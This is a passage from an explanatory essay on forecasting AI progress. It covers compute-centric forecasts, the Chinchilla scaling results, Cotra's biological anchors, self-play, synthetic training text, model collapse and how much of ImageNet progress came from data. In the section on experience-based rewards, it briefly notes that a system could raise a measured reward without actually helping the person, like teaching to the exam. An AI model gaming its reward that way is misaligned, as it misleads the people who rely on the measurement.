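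OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. The first method calculates it from the network's design and the number of examples processed, counting repeats. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of that speed they achieve, usually about a third. For AlexNet, the two estimates differ by less than 10%.

The chip method lets an outsider estimate a model's compute, perhaps to within a factor of two or three, without knowing anything about its training set. No similar method works for data, because developers often keep their training sets secret and even a published token count doesn't measure the text's quality. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* also points out that data and algorithms have no standard units.

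Some of OpenAI's compute figures depended on guesses about data. The commercial version of one translation system had trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the version in the published experiment, but for one epoch instead of ten, which implied 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI therefore multiplied its estimate by about 32, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

Policy researchers soon adopted the measure. CSET's *AI and Compute* builds on OpenAI's trend and says that the newest leading model often differs from earlier ones only in using a larger network and more powerful computers. Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI had overestimated the growth rate, but kept compute as its main measure.

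Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge, because computation kept getting cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He mentioned data only in passing, when he said that deep learning improved speech recognition with more computation and "huge training sets".

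Chess supports Sutton best, since Deep Blue won mainly by searching through positions. Speech recognition supports the data account as well as it supports his. Sutton was arguing against hand-built knowledge, as the 2009 Google essay had done, and the failure of hand-written rules doesn't show whether data or compute replaced them. He also wanted systems that make discoveries rather than contain what people have discovered. Language models fit that aim poorly, because they learn from what people have written.

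In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much scale reduces a model's loss. Doubling the parameters reduced loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6% and doubling the compute by about 3%, as long as nothing else was limiting. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 5.5 times the parameters but train on only 1.8 times the tokens.

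Their formulas showed that this advice could not hold forever. If data grows that slowly, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss possible with that much data. The two predictions cross at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than three times GPT-3's compute. Kaplan and colleagues thought these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They suggested that a model at this point might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

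Developers mostly followed the advice for two years. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 (530 billion) but trained on 10% fewer tokens (270 billion). By the usual formula, it used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, and none of that increase came from data.

### The Chinchilla experiments

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets, using more tokens for the smaller models so that total compute stayed the same. At every budget, loss was lowest at a medium size, because bigger models were trained on too little text and smaller ones were too small to benefit fully from theirs. As the budget grew, the best model size and the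 best number of tokens increased at nearly the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run. A model tested partway through that schedule performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so their results understated how well shorter runs could do. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

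According to the new results, the best size for a model trained with the compute DeepMind had used on Gopher was 40 to 70 billion parameters, rather than Gopher's 280 billion. The team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about four times as many tokens as Gopher.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
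| High-school reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Factual questions from memory (Natural Questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to be only 63.4% by June 2023. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of data, because Chinchilla also had a better rule for adjusting its parameters and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test questions. But Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on only four, so these differences are unlikely to explain the whole result.

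Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula of the kind that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used, with N parameters, D tokens and a floor of E:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a mistake in the published fit. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. The original program had stopped before finding the best values, as one of its lead authors confirmed. The published version implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla itself used about 20. The corrected version agrees with 20:

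loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The second and third terms show what limited each model's performance. The estimates below use the rounded token counts from Hoffmann and colleagues, 300 billion for Gopher and 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla.

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

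Gopher's limited training text raised its loss far more than its limited size did. To match Chinchilla's loss without more text, Gopher would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters and 7.8 times the compute. The two models' predicted losses differ by only 0.026, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

### How a trend in compute contains a trend in data

The Chinchilla rule can be used to convert a trend in training compute into a trend in data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If D is always 20 × N, compute is about 120 × N², so 10,000 times the compute means 100 times the parameters and 100 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendations for models of 10 billion and 1 trillion parameters differ by almost exactly these factors. The losses below come from the corrected formula.

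| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Tokens | 205 billion | 21.2 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.23 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Loss from limited size | 0.160 | 0.032 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.152 | 0.028 |
| Predicted total | 2.129 | 1.877 |

Loss falls by 0.252, with 0.128 coming from the extra parameters and 0.124 from the extra tokens. By this formula, about half of the improvement comes from data, though a chart of loss against compute shows only the total.

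A forecaster who sees only models built by this rule cannot tell how much of a gain comes from parameters and how much from tokens. Suppose a test score rises by 5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens and doesn't depend on parameters. Over the 10,000-fold increase in compute, the score rises by 10 points. If the score instead rose by 5 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and didn't depend on tokens, the chart would look the same. To separate the two effects, the forecaster needs models that don't all follow the rule, such as Gopher and Chinchilla.

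The split makes no difference to a forecast as long as developers keep following the rule, but it matters a lot if they run out of text. If the smaller model's developer used 10,000 times the compute to train a larger model on the same 205 billion tokens, the part of the loss above the floor would fall by 49%, compared with 81% if the data grew along with the model.

Data seems to have grown faster than the rule requires. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, cites estimates by Epoch AI that the compute used in leading models grew 4.2-fold a year and training sets 2.9-fold. Under the Chinchilla rule, data would have needed to grow only 2.05-fold a year, the square root of 4.2. On a logarithmic scale, data grew about three quarters as much as compute. The comparison is rough because the two trends may not cover the same models.

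### From the size of a brain to a date

The best-known compute-centric forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), predates Chinchilla. In this draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec and Kurzweil had earlier asked when a computer as fast as the brain would be cheap. Cotra also estimated the cost of training a program to run on such a computer.

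Her main method has five steps:

1. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Cotra allows for a less efficient artificial design and assumes 10^16.
2. She divides this by about 30, based on how many operations existing networks perform per parameter, to get about 3 × 10^14 parameters. This is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.
3. A scaling law turns the number of parameters, P, into a number of training examples, K × P^α.
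4. Each example has a length, the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before it's clear whether a change to it helped. This may be about a second for predicting a word, but months or years for learning to run a company.
5. Multiplying these figures gives the compute:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Time here is subjective, so one second is the time the model takes to process what a person takes in during a second. Cotra was very unsure about the horizon and used three ranges. For the middle range, with a median of 8.8 hours, she estimated 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Dividing that by 10^16 operations per second gives 3 × 10^18 seconds, or about 95 billion years of experience, split into roughly 100 trillion examples.

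She combined this method with three others. One uses the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up, and another uses all the computation our ancestors' nervous systems performed. The third gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Epoch AI lists the weight she gave each.

| Basis of the estimate | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human childhood and youth | 10^28 | 5% |
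| Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of hours to decades | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all these estimates are far too low.

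To turn an estimate of the compute needed into a date, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

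Data therefore affects how much compute a developer needs, but the forecast includes no check on whether the data will exist. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6,000 trillion tokens, nearly twice the estimated 3,100 trillion on the whole web, including private platforms. Training it would take about 10^31 FLOP, which is Cotra's median for short examples. Cotra's method dates this training run by when someone could pay for the chips.

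Chinchilla showed developers how to get better performance from the same compute, which should bring transformative AI closer, but it moves the date predicted by Cotra's method later. Cotra derives the number of parameters from the brain, so a rule that calls for more tokens per parameter increases the compute needed to train the model.

Cotra knew that the supply side of her model left out data. In an interview about her report (Filan, 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*), she said AI might arrive later than the model predicted because of "bottlenecks in terms of data and environments". An environment is the setting in which an AI system practises, such as a game or a simulated office. She thought this uncertainty was smaller than the uncertainty inside her model, whose compute estimates covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

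Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, also warns that the forecast assumes "computing power is the bottleneck". He thought it might be prohibitively difficult to give a model enough attempts at a task such as scientific research. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* discusses a related assumption, that running the model takes far more compute than running its environment. This is reasonable for text, which takes almost no compute to feed into a model, but a realistic simulation of a laboratory could take much more.

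### Later forecasts

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended this approach in 2023. His model keeps a compute requirement for advanced AI but adds a feedback loop, in which AI systems take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up further progress. It tracks effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A developer that has ten times as many chips and uses algorithms three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute.

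According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later analysis found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. An unexpected shortage of data would have made their forecasts too high. The efficiency part of effective compute usually includes better data, so better data may be one reason that progress beat these forecasts.

Other forecasters used scaling laws instead of the comparison with the brain. *Now this is forecasting* explains Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which uses these laws to predict performance from compute. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* describes the idea behind it. As a model's loss approaches the lowest achievable value, a trained judge needs a longer passage to tell the model's writing from a person's. The forecaster chooses a passage length, calculates the compute needed to fool the judge over that length,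 and then, as Cotra did, uses compute prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when that level will be reached.

This can imply an enormous amount of training text. Suppose an ideal judge wants odds of about 150 to 1, which takes 5 units of evidence on the same scale as the loss. On average, each token supplies evidence equal to the gap between the model's loss and the floor. For the trillion-parameter model above, the gap is 0.06, so the judge needs about 83 tokens. For the judge to need 1,000 tokens, the gap must be 0.005. By the corrected formula, this takes about a million times the compute and 19,000 trillion training tokens, 37 times the estimated text on the indexed web.

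*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relies less on the cost of a single training run. Its timeline extrapolates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, then estimates how much faster progress becomes once these agents automate AI research. Epoch AI points out that such forecasts depend heavily on the pace of software progress. Because software progress includes better data, a forecaster can assume rapid improvement in data without estimating it separately.

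### When compute can stand in for data

Compute is a good guide to data under three conditions, and developers have at times broken each of them.

| Condition | When it held | When it failed |
|---|---|---|
| There is plenty of unused data | GPT-3 trained on less than half of the web text OpenAI had prepared | Image researchers trained ever larger networks on the same 1.2 million photographs from 2012 to 2017 |
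| Quality stays about the same | DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla on nearly the same mixture of text | Developers switched from raw web pages to filtered and purpose-written text |
| Data grows in a steady proportion to compute | Developers followed the Chinchilla rule | Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute on less text |

The ratio of training data to model size varies widely between models. GPT-3 trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla on about 20, and the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 39. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 650 tokens per parameter counting only the parameters it uses for each token, but only 20 counting all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers go far beyond 20 because a small model is cheaper to run. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite evidence that the best ratio is lower when the text is better.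 A forecaster can therefore infer little about the training set from even an exact compute figure without also knowing the developer's strategy.

The practical argument for compute has weakened too. Epoch AI notes that the training compute of recent models is often unknown, and that too little is public about training after the text-prediction stage to establish a trend. It also observes that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and considers better data a more likely explanation than algorithms that work better at larger scale.

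### Whether data follows money

Defenders of compute-centric forecasts reply that developers who can spend billions on chips will also find or buy the data they need. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions on data, including practice environments. Karnofsky argues more generally that if money, talent and computing power are plentiful and one weakness holds AI back, researchers have decades to fix it before the dates in Cotra's forecast.

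The growth rates that CeSIA cites partly support this reply. Hardware performance improved 1.35-fold a year, so the remaining 3.1-fold annual growth in compute had to come from using more chips or running them for longer, both of which cost money. If a developer's spending on data grows at the same rate and data prices stay constant, the developer can buy 3.1 times as much data each year, while the Chinchilla rule requires only about twice as much.

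That calculation is too optimistic about scarce expertise, because the price of specialists' time rises when several companies compete for it. Purchased data would also start from a small base, since developers got most of their text for free. And image recognition after 2012 shows that data can lag for years even when chips are available.

The reply, if right, supports only the predicted dates. When the same budget pays for both chips and text, a forecast based on compute can be accurate even if half of the improvement comes from the text.

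Money helps least with data that takes a long time to produce. A developer can pay for a million attempts at an hour-long task, but to find out whether a business plan works after a year, it must wait a year or build a convincing simulation. Cotra suggested that people could instead reward early steps that usually lead to success later, as adults do when they praise a child for finishing homework. Developers would then need training data made up of judgements from people who can recognise those steps.

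## Turning compute into data by self-play and synthetic text

Board games are the easiest case for a developer who wants to buy data with computing power. A computer can play a whole game in minutes or less, and the rules determine who won, so nobody has to write or label anything. One turn of the self-play loop has four steps:

1. A program plays a game against itself, choosing the moves that its network rates most likely to win.
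2. It records the positions and the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts these results better.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games, which are usually of a higher standard and make better training examples.

### Backgammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program at IBM that learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted its neural network after each move. If the network put White's chance of winning at 60%, and at 70% one move later, training raised its estimate for the earlier position. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the later estimate.

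Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, had learned from 400 games he played against himself, with each of his moves treated as the best one available. TD-Gammon started from random parameters, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 for human players. After 200,000 games, with only the positions of the checkers as input, it played about as well as Neurogammon. It became much stronger when Tesauro added inputs he had designed by hand, such as the strength of a blockade, so the best version still contained human knowledge. After 1.5 million games, that version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Experts gave up an opening move that had been standard for 30 years because the program rated another one higher.

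Tesauro thought the dice had helped. They lead the program into varied positions and ensure that even random games eventually end. In a game without dice, a program playing itself may reach only a few kinds of position and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work against itself.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's first successful Go program relied on human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to imitate strong players on a Go server, and it chose the players' move 57% of the time. They then had the network play earlier versions of itself for a day, training it to make the moves from games it won more likely. The resulting network beat the one trained only to imitate humans in more than 80% of games.

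The human games were too few for another task, predicting the winner from a position. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so the team's 29.4 million positions contained only 160,000 results. A network trained on them memorised the games, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-played game, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

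In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then dropped the human games altogether. Before each move, their program AlphaGo Zero uses its network to guide 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training brings the network's first guess closer to the search result, and its prediction of the winner closer to the actual outcome, so the next search starts from better guesses.

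| | AlphaGo, 2015 version | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version |
|---|---|---|
| Human positions | 29.4 million | None |
| Self-played games | About 31 million | 4.9 million |
| Training time | 3 weeks on human moves, 1 day of self-play, 1 week on predicting winners | About 3 days |
| Match result | 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. AlphaGo Lee was the version that defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. The score exaggerates the benefit of learning without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A fairer test compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained on human moves. The human-trained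 version was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training.

Most of AlphaGo Zero's computation went into generating its training examples. At about 150 moves per game, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move require roughly 1.2 trillion evaluations of the network. Training processed 1.4 billion positions. Even if training on a position takes three times as many operations as evaluating it, producing the data took about 270 times as much computation as training on it. OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute ends with AlphaGo Zero, so the compute at the top of that chart was mostly used to produce data.

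### What a checker adds

Self-play works because the rules of the game determine which moves win, and this corrects the network's mistakes, but ordinary text has no such rules. Suppose a language model assigns a 70% probability to a town having 40,000 inhabitants and 30% to it having 50,000. If it writes a million sentences stating the town's population, about 700,000 will contain the first figure. Training the model on them teaches it to give that figure 70% of the time, as it already did. The sentences depend only on the model's parameters and on random numbers, so they contain no new information about the town.

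A model's own output can supply new information if a program checks it. If a model solves a certain kind of equation in one attempt out of eight, the program can substitute each answer into the equation and keep only the correct ones. Selecting one outcome in eight adds 3 bits of information. Banko and Brill's classifiers had no checker when they labelled their own training text in 2001, and accuracy fell sharply when every label was accepted.

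Training a model on its own unchecked text can still help if writing out the steps produces conclusions the model would not have reached in a single guess. The model then makes better use of the information it has learned, but its factual errors remain.

### Textbooks, distillation and rewriting

Synthetic training text often comes from a more capable model, which gives the model trained on it new information. In 2023 Microsoft trained Phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of filtered code and text from the web and about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 51% of the problems in a standard programming test, while StarCoder, with 12 times as many parameters and a trillion training tokens, solved 34%. By the usual formula, training Phi-1 took about 1/240 of the compute used to train StarCoder, not counting the compute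 used to train GPT-3.5. The exercises also resembled the test problems in form, which probably helped.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Phi-4's developers found synthetic text particularly useful for reasoning, but acknowledged that it could weaken a model's grasp of facts and make the model more likely to invent them.

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's output. The teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the one word that occurred. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This is a compute multiplier of more than 30 only if we exclude the compute used to train BERT.

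A third approach is to have a model rewrite existing web pages, for instance as encyclopedia articles or as questions and answers. Because the facts come from the page, the model is less likely to make them up. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) cites a project that rephrased two trillion tokens this way.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new training set of the same size, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

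*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Rare facts are especially easy to lose. If a model mentions a fact once in 10,000 sentences on average, a sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out, in which case the next model, trained on that sample, cannot recover it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the same process for a bell curve. If each new curve takes its variance from 100 samples of the last one, the variance shrinks by 1% per generation on average. About 37% is left after 100 generations, and the variance eventually reaches zero.

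These experiments mostly replace the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if developers keep all earlier data, including the real data, and add each generation's synthetic data to it. To see why, suppose each generation estimates people's average height from equally large batches of measurements, and v is the expected squared error from one batch.

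- If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds another v, so the error after n generations is n × v.
- If the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data and adds v/n². The total is v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.64 × v.

The error stays bounded but is still higher than the error from the real measurements alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that a model trained on too much accumulated synthetic data performs worse than one trained only on real data. Other researchers argue that accumulation merely delays collapse, and one group found that a small model was harmed when just 1% of its training data was synthetic. Researchers also define collapse differently. Some include any lasting loss compared with real data, while others reserve the word for errors that keep growing.

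Developers are unlikely to repeat Shumailov's main experiment by accident, because old crawls of the web remain available. New text is the harder problem, because it is increasingly difficult to tell which new web pages a person wrote. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that without enough fresh real data, collapse typically appears within a few generations.

### How much synthetic text to use

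Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With large training sets, a mixture of one third rewritten web pages and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The web text was unfiltered, so part of this gain may come from cleanup during rewriting. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse.

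The best proportion varies a lot between studies.

| Study | Synthetic text | Size of trained model | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Pages rewritten in clear prose | 0.2 to 1 billion parameters | About 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | Pages rewritten as questions and answers | 0.2 to 1 billion | 50%, falling to 30% at larger scale |
| Kang and colleagues | Textbooks | 0.2 to 1 billion | Often under 5%, rising with scale |
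| Niklaus and colleagues | Pages rewritten as tables, tutorials, exercises or lists of questions | 1.2 billion | 60% to 80% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | New documents, without a stronger teacher | 3 billion | About 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | New documents, without a stronger teacher | 6 billion | About 25% |

The last two rows come from *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that successful projects have typically kept synthetic text below 20% and checked its correctness.

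Some of the difference comes from how researchers measure success. Kang and colleagues measured loss on human text, while Niklaus and colleagues used tests made up largely of questions. In the Niklaus experiments, rewriting pages as tables with a question attached raised one reading comprehension score by almost 19 points, but lowered a score for choosing a sensible continuation of a text from 9.25 to 7.66. Someone who wants good test results will therefore use more synthetic text than someone who wants a model of how people write.

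Rewriting text does not require a large model. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from using rewriting models with more than about a billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found none beyond 8 billion. When asked to turn pages into mathematical problems, one model gave complete solutions in only 68% of a sample, while another gave them in all of its sample. The first model's output still made the better training set, apparently because it was more varied. Of the second model's 1,000 texts, 115 began with the same words.

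Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how well rewriting can substitute for more real text. They started with 200 million tokens of web text and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite every page 32 times. This lowered the loss as much as having 1.48 times as much real text would have, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to help much. The rewrites contain about 3.7 billion tokens but helped only as much as 96 million new real ones, less than 3% of that number. Inserting explanations that connect the parts of each page raised the multiple to 1.80. Some of the benefit may be distillation, because the Llama model had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues think this is not the whole explanation, but they did not try a rewriting model trained only on the 200 million tokens.

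### Problems with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming allow something closer to self-play. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, started from a model pretrained on ordinary text. It wrote several solutions to each problem. A program compared the final answers with the known answer, or ran the code against tests, and training made the better-scoring solutions more likely. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, although this training included no written solutions for it to imitate.

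Distilling such a model is easier than repeating its training. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter model the same kind of practice, and the model scored 47% on the competition. Another copy of it scored 73% after distillation from R1, the finished version of the system.

Proofs in a formal language are even better suited to this method, because a program can check every step. Silver and Sutton (2025) report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. To give it problems to work on, DeepMind had a model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because a computer can still check a proof of a mistranslated problem.

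DeepSeek took a similar approach with Prover-V2 in 2025. A large model broke theorems into steps, a smaller model searched for formal proofs of those steps, and the completed proofs became training examples. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs in ordinary language, so the company had to train a second model to grade them, starting from experts' scores. Developers have published much less about the models behind the proofs of 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much of those models' ability comes from practice on checked problems and how much from mathematics that people wrote.

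This method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts can learn from it, but only with a lot of compute, and one that never solves it learns nothing from the checker. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game has a winner, however badly both sides play. A language model with random parameters would practically never write a valid proof, so it first has to learn from human text.

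### Experience in place of human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", expect experience to become far more important than human data. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that can still improve a strong system, and that this data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. A fixed method of producing synthetic text doesn't solve the problem, because a system that keeps improving soon outgrows it. The experience a system gains by acting, as in self-play, becomes more instructive as the system improves.

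Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring program or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. If an expert instead scores a system's proposals without trying them, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Users would say what they want and how satisfied they are, and a network would use this feedback to combine the measurements into a reward.

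AlphaProof and the mathematical proofs of 2026 support the claim about discoveries, but they don't show that human data is unnecessary, since AlphaProof began with human proofs. Extending the argument to health or climate is much more speculative. A program can check millions of proofs in a day, but a patient's health may take months to respond to advice, and many other things affect it in the meantime. A system could also improve the measurement without helping the person, such as by teaching to the exam. Silver and Sutton answer that user feedback can correct a badly chosen reward, but that brings back some of the human judgement they hoped to do without.

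### Who gets the credit

Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* quotes Silver as saying, after AlphaGo Zero's success, that "algorithms matter much more" than data or compute. AlphaGo Zero's better network design supports his view, as does its match against AlphaGo Lee, in which AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialised chips and AlphaGo Lee used 48. But those counts cover only the hardware used during play, and few systems of the time had used as much compute in training as AlphaGo Zero.

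The games AlphaGo Zero played against itself were data in the ordinary sense, and it would have learned nothing without them. But they were not a separate bottleneck, because anyone with the program and enough chips could make more. Compute-centric forecasts are therefore well justified for games and less so for language models, which need human text to start with and people to write the problems, tests and proof checkers.

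Forecasters can also underestimate how much compute contributes. The usual formula counts the compute used to train on text, but not the compute used to generate it. If a developer generates 100 solutions and trains only on the one that passes a check, generating them takes about 200 operations per parameter for each token kept, compared with 6 for training. In distillation, the formula also omits the compute used to train the teacher. A forecaster who looks only at the student's training run will credit better data or algorithms with an improvement that came partly from compute used elsewhere.

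### Where checking is expensive

In 1995 Tesauro contrasted backgammon with financial trading, where a program may have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from. More compute lets the program train on that data more times but doesn't add to the market's history. Drug trials, business strategy and political advice present the same difficulty, because nobody can repeat the same situation thousands of times.

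For other work, such as a legal opinion, the result is available immediately, but judging it takes an expert. A model can grade answers inexpensively using an expert's checklist, but it is less reliable than a proof checker. If it gives higher scores to confident answers, it will train the model being graded to sound confident. More computation then produces more examples of the same mistake until a human reviewer catches it.

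## Measuring how much progress came from data

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates how much compute, algorithms and data each contributed to a decade of progress on ImageNet. Epoch AI puts the shares at roughly 45% for more compute, 45% for better algorithms and 10% for larger training sets. Later studies of language models attribute anywhere from none to about two thirds of progress to data. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define data and score models.

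### Where the 10% comes from

Erdil and Besiroglu collected the accuracy of about a hundred networks, with the year, training compute and number of training images for each. They then fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the other three numbers:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Compute and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used in 2012. The year represents progress in algorithms, since a later network usually does better with the same compute and number of images.

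With AlexNet's inputs, the formula gives an accuracy of 60.7%. With ten years of better algorithms, 1,000 times the compute and 1,000 times the images, it gives 89.2%. Each input's share of the 28.5-point gain depends on the order in which the inputs are changed, so the Shapley method averages over all orders.

| Order of improvements | Points from algorithms | Points from compute | Points from data |
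|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, compute, data | 20.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Algorithms, data, compute | 20.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Compute, algorithms, data | 10.4 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| Compute, data, algorithms | 10.2 | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| Data, algorithms, compute | 20.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Data, compute, algorithms | 10.2 | 15.1 | 3.2 |
| Average | 15.4 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| Share of the gain | 54% | 33% | 13% |

In this example, data accounts for only 13% of the progress, although the number of images grows as much as compute does. The fixed size of ImageNet's standard training set therefore can't be the only reason for the low figure. Another reason is that the fitted formula assigns little value to extra images, but that estimate is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their sample was too small to estimate the effect of data precisely without additional statistical assumptions.

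The published average of 10% depends heavily on how many image researchers kept training on the same photographs. AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, both trained on the standard 1.28 million photographs, so none of the progress between them is credited to data. The share credited to data is 12% to 15% between AlexNet and three later networks trained on much larger collections. It rises to between 21% and 28% if the starting point is instead ResNet-50 or the similar ResNeXt-101.

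The method also measures data only by the number of images, so accuracy gains from cleaner labels or more varied pictures would count as algorithmic progress. It attributes no progress to ImageNet itself, because AlexNet and its successors all used it.

### What studies call algorithmic progress

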